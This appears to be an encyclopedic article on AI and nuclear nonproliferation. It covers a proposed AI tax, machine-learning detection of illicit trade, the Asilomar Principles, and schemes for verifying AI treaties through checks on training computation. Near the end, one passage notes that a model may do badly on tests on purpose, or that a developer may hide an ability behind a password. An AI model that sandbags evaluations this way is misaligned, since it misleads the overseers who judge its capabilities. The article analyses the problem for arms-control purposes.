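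The nuclear risk is different because a bomb-maker still needs fissile material, precision manufacturing and a means of delivery. Shaw and colleagues think it is legitimate to worry about terrorists using AI to build a "bomb in a cave", but they do not want that worry to define the field. They think AI could eventually give more help to technically advanced states that are close to a weapon. *Revolution or Evolution?*, a paper by Bajema and Zarka from the Vienna center, examines whether AI could open new routes to weapons of mass destruction, which in the past relied heavily on human expertise, physical materials and infrastructure. A single CBRN score would combine quite different dangers, and a scheme designed around non-state groups could miss the states most able to use AI for a nuclear program.

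Diplomats did not take up the proposal. Pan and Cheng had hoped that the 2026 NPT Review Conference would discuss beneficial uses of AI and urge states to report on their incentive schemes, but negotiators removed all language on AI from the draft text, according to Shaw and colleagues. Perry World House reports that the conference ended in May without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. Pan and Cheng had warned that the need for consensus made this forum slow. The outcome is therefore weak evidence against a tax, but it shows that the NPT was a poor place to start one.

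Scholars have cited the article more for its description of the problem than for its remedy. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, cite it among several works on the prospect that language models will replace some of the skilled staff a bomb program needs. They also cite it, along with Bajema's primer for diplomats, as an example of "nonproliferation optimism". The label fits Pan and Cheng's hopes for AI as a detection tool but not their alarm about open-weight models. Allison and Herzog do not discuss the tax. Herzog is Pan's colleague at CNS, so these citations are weak evidence of how the article has been received elsewhere.

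### AI as a detection tool

Pan and Cheng base their optimism on examples such as a project at two U.S. laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, where researchers are developing a model to find anomalies in the operating data of reprocessing plants. A small, steady theft of plutonium can go undetected in yearly accounts because the loss falls within measurement error. A model that has learned the pattern of normal operations might alert IAEA inspectors sooner. Pan and Cheng also expect language models to help officials identify controlled goods and investigate the companies buying them.

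Pan returned to detection in *Next-Generation OSINT*, an article he wrote alone for a special issue of *The Nonproliferation Review* in 2026. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS), which has long practised open-source intelligence (OSINT), says the article is about how AI is transforming open-source monitoring of nuclear and missile threats. Shaw and colleagues cite it when they suggest that applying machine learning to satellite images may help analysts notice changes at sensitive sites. An analyst who watches hundreds of sites cannot study every new image closely, so software that picks out the few with new buildings or unusual traffic would save a good deal of time.

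Other researchers' projects show how this kind of monitoring works with trade records. NTI and C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used an autoencoder, a type of model that banks often use to detect credit card fraud. An autoencoder compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on mostly ordinary trade, it reconstructs ordinary records well and unusual ones badly:

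anomaly score = difference between the original record and the reconstruction

Analysts then investigate the records with the highest scores. According to NTI's *Signals in the Noise*, this monitoring depends on access to relevant datasets and subject experts, and it still needs work to handle uneven data and regional differences in trade. Physics Today's *new tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation* describes related work that used machine learning to standardise company names, a tedious job that slows investigations. Arterburn, one of the researchers, said that other algorithms found high-risk trading patterns faster and more accurately than trained analysts. Lee, Lim and Yim (2026), in *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade*, used trade data for a broader purpose, to assess the proliferation risk of developing nuclear power.

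A high score is far from proof of a violation, because illicit nuclear trade is so rare. As an invented example, suppose that 200 of four million records are illicit, and that a very good system finds 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging one legitimate record in a thousand. It would flag 180 illicit records and about 4,000 legitimate ones, so only about one flag in 23 would be correct. Such flags are useful for deciding where to look, but it would be reckless to accuse a state based on a flag alone.

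Few real satellite images of nuclear plants are suitable for training detectors, so researchers sometimes generate artificial ones. *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), which describes images made for a verification exercise, warns that existing ideas of what a nuclear plant looks like influence the results. A detector trained on such images might do well on typical plants but miss an unusual one, and a state hiding a plant would have good reason to make it unusual. The final assembly of a weapon is even harder to see, because it can take place in a small laboratory, as Allison and Herzog point out.

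They go on to model a race between technologies that help states hide a nuclear program and technologies that help others find one. They give concealment a score of 20 in 2025 and detection a score of 50. The gap between the scores determines the chance of catching a program:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap)), where gap = concealment − detection

The chance of detecting a secret program is about 98 percent if detection is ten points ahead of concealment, and about 12 percent if concealment is ten points ahead. Allison and Herzog assume that a state attempts such a program about once every twenty years, and calculate the probability that at least one goes undetected within a decade.

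| Doubling time of concealment technology at first | With ordinary detection upgrades | With large, early detection upgrades |
|---|---:|---:|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If states also become more willing to try as their chances improve, the probabilities in the fastest case rise to 76 percent with ordinary upgrades and 59 percent with large ones. Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. Much of the result comes from the limits they choose. Concealment can rise towards 120, but detection reaches only 82 even with large upgrades, so detectors must lose if concealment improves fast enough.

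The model is still useful for judging Pan and Cheng's scheme, whose offsets would pay for better detection. Better detection helps a great deal when AI improves slowly but very little when it improves fast. In that case, Allison and Herzog favour controls on AI models and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. Governments would then need to rely much more on the tax or outright limits than on offsets.

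### The Asilomar Principles

Pan spoke on a panel at a CNS meeting on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, held on 8 and 9 April 2026 at the Asilomar Conference Grounds in Pacific Grove, near Monterey. More than 100 experts attended from universities, governments, national laboratories, AI companies and elsewhere. CNS chose the site partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA, then a new method of combining genes from different organisms.

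*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) followed on 18 June and sets out seven principles. Pan is one of its five named authors, all of whom have positions at CNS. The conference secretariat drew on the discussions and adopted the principles, but the participants did not adopt them as a body. Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and multiple states have endorsed the need for a continuing Asilomar process, which is different from endorsing the principles. CNS and two partners plan a second conference for April 2027.

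Most of the principles concern broad aims, such as keeping decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control and sharing the benefits of AI widely. Principle 4, the closest to Pan's work with Cheng, is that developers should assess new capabilities before release, consider whether these make weapons easier to acquire or use, and support stronger oversight as the risks grow. Early assessment matters most for open-weight models because developers cannot recall them after release. The principle also covers companies' legal, financial and institutional obligations, which should reflect the priority of preventing extinction. A tax could count as a financial obligation, but Berke and colleagues do not propose one.

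They also do not say what test result should stop a release, or who should decide. Herzog and colleagues suggest a standing forum in which AI companies and outside security experts would jointly identify capabilities that need closer scrutiny or limits. They point out that companies learn of new dangers first but have often not restricted their own valuable products. The day before the conference, however, Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. A forum could make such decisions more consistent, but without legal powers it would depend on the companies' goodwill. Pan and Cheng had proposed a tax because companies lacked sufficient incentive to act.

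Principle 5 deals with AI in monitoring and verification. Berke and colleagues accept that AI could greatly improve the detection of secret weapons programs, but they want it to meet existing standards for explaining results, tracing data and holding people accountable. They also want it to protect privacy and prevent leaks of sensitive nuclear and biological information. These requirements suit the trade example, where most flags are wrong, because an inspector who questions a state about a shipment needs to know why the software flagged it and where the record came from.

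The principle also requires developers and inspectors to protect the monitoring models. A state that obtained a copy of a model could run its own planned purchases through it, changing the route or the buyer until the model stopped flagging them. That makes it risky to publish how a model works. But an accused state will want to examine the method, and other governments may not believe a result they cannot check. Berke and colleagues do not say how to reconcile these demands with the need for secrecy. Inspectors could use a secret model to choose where to look, then build their case on evidence they can show, such as photographs, shipping documents and samples from the site.

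## The Oxford report on verifying AI agreements

A state that joined an AI treaty would also have to prove to foreign governments what its computers had been doing without revealing any secrets they held, such as military plans or a company's most valuable model. Harack and colleagues addressed this problem in the report that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published on 3 July 2025. They concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, and that within a few years they could probably verify detailed rules on what data centers compute.

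Pan is eighth of the 27 authors, who are listed in roughly descending order of contribution and do not necessarily agree with every claim. There is no record of how much he wrote or how he joined the project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's page about the report by Harack and colleagues names the institute's two contributors but not the sections they worked on. There is no evidence that Pan wrote the passages on nuclear treaties, and other authors also come from security research, such as Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies leaves the report off its list of Pan's articles, but this means little because the list also omits his article with Cheng.

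### Assumptions and ratings

Harack and colleagues deliberately chose difficult assumptions so that their methods would still work if technology and politics developed badly. They assume that developers can split the training of a large model among many data centers with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors cannot watch only the largest sites. They assume that algorithms may improve quickly, which would let developers build more capable models with the same compute (specialised AI chips and the processing they supply). They also expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, and they allow for treaties that regulate even this work in detail.

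These assumptions are pessimistic about technology and secrecy, but not about political will. Harack and colleagues accept that without it most AI computation will remain unverifiable, and their ratings for the future suppose five years of serious effort. They sort possible agreements into five families and rate an example or two from each:

| Family | Example | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
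|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Transfer resources | Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Work towards an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detect and respond to emergencies in computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate | Rules on data center computation | No | Yes |
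| Regulate | Rules on AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A state can count the chips it receives, but transfers face political limits because the sender has to accept the risk that the recipient will misuse the chips. Pooling is easier because members of a joint project can usually see what becomes of their contributions, as they could in the European Coal and Steel Community. Weapons are the hardest case because almost any detail of their design could help an enemy devise countermeasures.

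The ratings are the authors' judgement, based on published research and informal discussions across disciplines, not on trials. The authors estimate that a crash program could cover a few key data centers in about a year, and that a more robust system would take one to three years. In *AI Verification* (April 2026), Harack still estimated that the remaining work would take a few years, which suggests that no government had started such a program.

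### Checking a training run

Harack and colleagues consider several rules, including a limit on total computation. For example, two states might agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (an invented figure). Harack and colleagues call the state that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. Under this agreement, each state would play both roles.

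The Prover starts by declaring its data centers and chips. The Verifier's inspectors count the hardware and trace the connections, and its analysts compare the declaration with satellite images and other intelligence. The Verifier now knows the size of each site but not what it computes, because the same chips can do many jobs.

The two sides then fit narrow-purpose devices to the network that links the chips. The devices turn the traffic into cryptographic commitments, short codes like those in the warhead passport, which would expose any later change to the data without revealing its contents. Harack and colleagues think this could be quicker than adding new circuits to the AI chips. Nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, and new chips would take years to replace the old ones. An older type of factory could make a simple device while both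 states watch, perhaps within months. Inspectors would confirm that the data center has no other network equipment, and sensors would guard against later changes.

The Prover trains its model in private and sends the Verifier only the codes. Later the Verifier chooses some of the codes, and the Prover takes the data behind them to a neutral data center, preferably in a third country, that both states have inspected and jointly control. The data include the training plan (the training data, algorithm and settings) and a transcript of the run with intermediate versions of the model. A computer there recalculates the codes to confirm that these are the original data. It can then repeat stretches of the training to check that they produce the recorded model, and add up the operations. The Verifier learns whether the run stayed within the limit but sees neither the model nor the data.

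The Prover might also have used its chips for something it left out of the records. The check for this resembles the IAEA's plutonium accounts:

largest hidden computation = (chips × speed × time) − computation accounted for

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 30 days they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. If the records account for 95 percent of that, including idle time, at most 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations are unrecorded. Someone cheating at this one site would need nearly eight months to reach the limit. With twenty such sites, they could combine the unrecorded computation and reach it in about 12 days, so the assumption about split training matters a great deal.

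Harack and colleagues suggest random checks as a remedy. If the Verifier examines 1 percent of all workloads and the Prover has cut a banned run into 1,000 pieces, the chance of examining at least one piece is over 99.9 percent. The Verifier would still have to recognise that the piece was part of a banned run. Random checks also can't detect a data center that the Prover never declared, so the Verifier would need its own intelligence to look for one.

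The neutral data center is the weakest part of the plan. It would hold both the Prover's model and the Verifier's tests, which have to stay secret so that the Prover cannot train a model just to pass them. Each side might want the right to wipe or destroy the memory on its own authority. Harack and colleagues admit that the main security problems have no publicly known robust solution and call the facility "a major crux".

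The report describes a second version of the scheme that replaces the network devices with confidential computing, a feature of some AI chips that hides data from the computer's operator while certifying which program ran. States could use both versions at once. If a cheat has a 20 percent chance of beating one version and a 5 percent chance of beating the other, and the two are independent, the chance of beating both is 1 percent. But both versions rely on the neutral data center, so a break-in there could defeat them both.

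Checking afterwards would also let the Prover finish a banned model before the Verifier found out. States could instead lock the chips until a training plan had passed inspection. This would prevent more violations, but if the Verifier held the key, it would gain power over the Prover's hardware.

### Nuclear precedents

Years of scientific work on verification helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible. Until 1987, the superpowers had verified their nuclear arms agreements without on-site inspectors. Remote monitoring would not be enough for rules on AI, because a satellite can photograph a data center but can't show what it is computing. The treaty also provides a realistic standard for verification. George Shultz, the U.S. Secretary of State, testified in 1988 that absolute verification did not exist, but that the treaty's successive layers of checks were sufficient.

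Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe one of these layers. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could tell them apart with a neutron detector, without seeing the warheads. The neutral data center is an attempt to verify a computation in a similar way, without revealing it to inspectors.

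A data center should be easier for inspectors to visit than a missile base, because a person walking through sees mainly the layout, equipment and cables that they came to check. Inspectors could check a site at the start and return for spot checks, but there are too many chips to examine each one often. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, shipped about 3.8 million for data centers in 2023 alone.

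In an exceptional dispute, a human assessor might study secret data inside the neutral data center and send out a single yes or no, perhaps with a flag visible from a distance. Nobody can wipe an assessor's memory, so in the extreme case the assessor might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations, which helps explain why they rely heavily on software.

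A treaty body could inspect data centers directly, or it could check that each government enforces the agreed rules at home, as happens in civil aviation. Direct inspection would give the Verifier better information, while the indirect system would make it easier for the Prover to protect its secrets. The report does not propose an IAEA for AI, and it takes no position on whether states need an international institution at all. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares the IAEA's tools with AI governance one mechanism at a time, which is probably more useful than accepting or rejecting the whole agency as a model.

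All these choices involve what Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness a state needs to show compliance may expose secrets and make it less secure. Saddam Hussein, for example, obstructed UN weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The problem is worse when a check reveals more than it needs to, and milder when the other side's spies already know most of what the check would reveal.

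Warhead verification involves the same tradeoff. In Occasional Paper 64, as in the Oxford scheme, the host commits to secret records and later reveals selected ones. Both plans also put sensors around the secret object rather than inside it. Occasional Paper 64 puts them on trucks and gates, and the Oxford scheme puts them on networks.

Pan co-wrote both, but their similarity does not show why he took part in the Oxford report. Harack and colleagues say their main inspiration was Yonadav Shavit's 2023 proposal for checking AI training. They also cite a 2019 cryptographic scheme for treaty declarations by Philippe, Glaser and Felten. Researchers elsewhere have also worked on the warhead problem. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) describes a Chinese AI system that uses partly obscured radiation signals to judge whether a warhead is real without learning its design.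 Inspectors would have to trust the AI, and Harack and colleagues face the same difficulty with the software that would check computations.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A computation is easier to check than a warhead's journey in one respect, because the Verifier can run it again. But copying a model leaves the original intact, so accounting cannot detect it the way it can detect missing plutonium or chips. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data.

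A computing limit would also go out of date faster than a limit on plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as useful to a bomb-maker now as it was decades ago, but better algorithms can make a model under the computing limit as capable as one that used to exceed it, so states would have to keep renegotiating the limit.

Limits on what models can do raise a further problem, because a model may do badly on a test on purpose, or its developer may hide an ability behind a password. The Verifier could then know exactly how the Prover trained a model and still misjudge what it can do. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can validate independently, and that AI researchers have no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance. This objection is serious for limits on abilities but weaker for limits on computation, which the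 Verifier can measure.

Fujimoto and Benz also cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's points that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments led nuclear development, and that AI may change too quickly for negotiations to keep up. They think it may be too early for AI arms control and suggest that states begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness rather than agreed limits. Harack and colleagues concede that, on a pessimistic reading of history, states have never significantly restrained an important military technology for which they had no substitute.

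### Does the report contradict Pan's April 2025 article?

Three months before the Oxford report, Pan and Cheng called controls modelled on arms verification or safeguards "no longer sufficient". They were worried about a terrorist group with a downloaded model, while Harack and colleagues deal mainly with states and data centers. The two teams largely agree about downloaded models. Harack and colleagues consider small changes to a model "nearly impossible to fully govern" once copies have spread widely, because such changes need little compute.

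That removes the direct contradiction, but some tension remains. Pan and Cheng made an exception for activities that governments control, but not for AI development. They thought economic incentives suited AI development better because companies lead it. Harack and colleagues would regulate the same companies through agreements between their governments.

The two publications also disagree about the resources needed to train a leading model. Pan and Cheng thought DeepSeek had disproved the idea that only billion-dollar companies with huge amounts of hardware could do it. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about verification partly because training even a moderately important system cost at least tens of millions of dollars and the most powerful ones needed highly visible infrastructure. They allow for cheaper training by assuming fast algorithmic progress, but if training did become cheaper,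 a treaty would have to cover many more sites.

A developer's decision to release a model affects both the state and non-state problems, because the model moves from a data center that a treaty could cover to a situation where anyone may have a copy. Shaw and colleagues argue that such decisions can directly affect the risks from weapons of mass destruction. States could agree to test models before release and keep the dangerous ones in verified locations, which would give some protection against users whom no inspector could reach. Such an agreement would not affect copies already in circulation or bind countries outside it. It is unknown whether Pan would reconcile the two publications in this way.

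### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Their publisher, a U.S. think tank called the National Institute for Public Policy, had issued an earlier version on 13 July (NIPP, 2026). Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American law would hold the United States to it. They also think China is behind in leading models and advanced chips, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

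Dodge and Hochberg consider verification almost impossible because one model can do legal work, write phishing emails and help with protein design in a single day, and an inspector who counted the equipment would notice no difference. They state in a footnote that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues address cheating by designing their methods for a state that will cheat whenever it can get away with it. The inventory argument applies to a treaty that only counts objects, but Harack and colleagues propose checking the computations. Dodge and Hochberg list chip-hours and model weights among the things that inspections cannot cover, but they don't discuss the cryptographic methods that could.

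Their example is a stronger objection to rules on how people use models. Harack and colleagues agree that such rules are generally harder to verify than rules on training. A request to find a flaw in a program may come from someone defending the program or someone attacking it, and the model may give both the same answer.

Dodge and Hochberg also describe how badly existing chip controls work. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. But the alternative to a treaty that Dodge and Hochberg prefer, in which the United States denies China chips, software and expertise, depends on the same controls. A Verifier would struggle to be sure it had found every chip, but under a treaty it would at least have declarations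 to check and the right to enter declared sites.

Their historical argument is harder to answer. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did too little to stop it. Verification cannot make governments respond to the violations it reveals. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that agreements need enforcement but leave most of that subject aside. They suggest that states could place some of their compute in neutral countries, so that a state that left the agreement would lose the use of that compute. This would make leaving less attractive, but a state that expected a decisive advantage from AI might leave anyway.

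### Newer verification tools

Dodge and Hochberg argue, finally, that proprietary models make effective verification impossible. A recent demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic suggests otherwise, at least among organisations that want to cooperate. According to Harack, it showed that several parties could inspect a program together and then run it on each party's private data without exposing that data. Outside evaluators, most of whom can now only query the finished model, could use this method to examine a company's training data or model weights. Harack thinks the approach could work at scale now because recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing.

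Other researchers have concentrated on the chips. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a plain-language version of a 2024 paper by Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the Oxford report, and Lisa Thiergart. Scher and Thiergart want to know where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Armies may not want to reveal where their chips are, so Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centers in shipping containers, which inspectors could verify before armies moved them to secret locations.

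Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. A state that owns a data center can also open the machines and tamper with them. For military systems he still relies on a secure neutral data center, which he says is for states to build.
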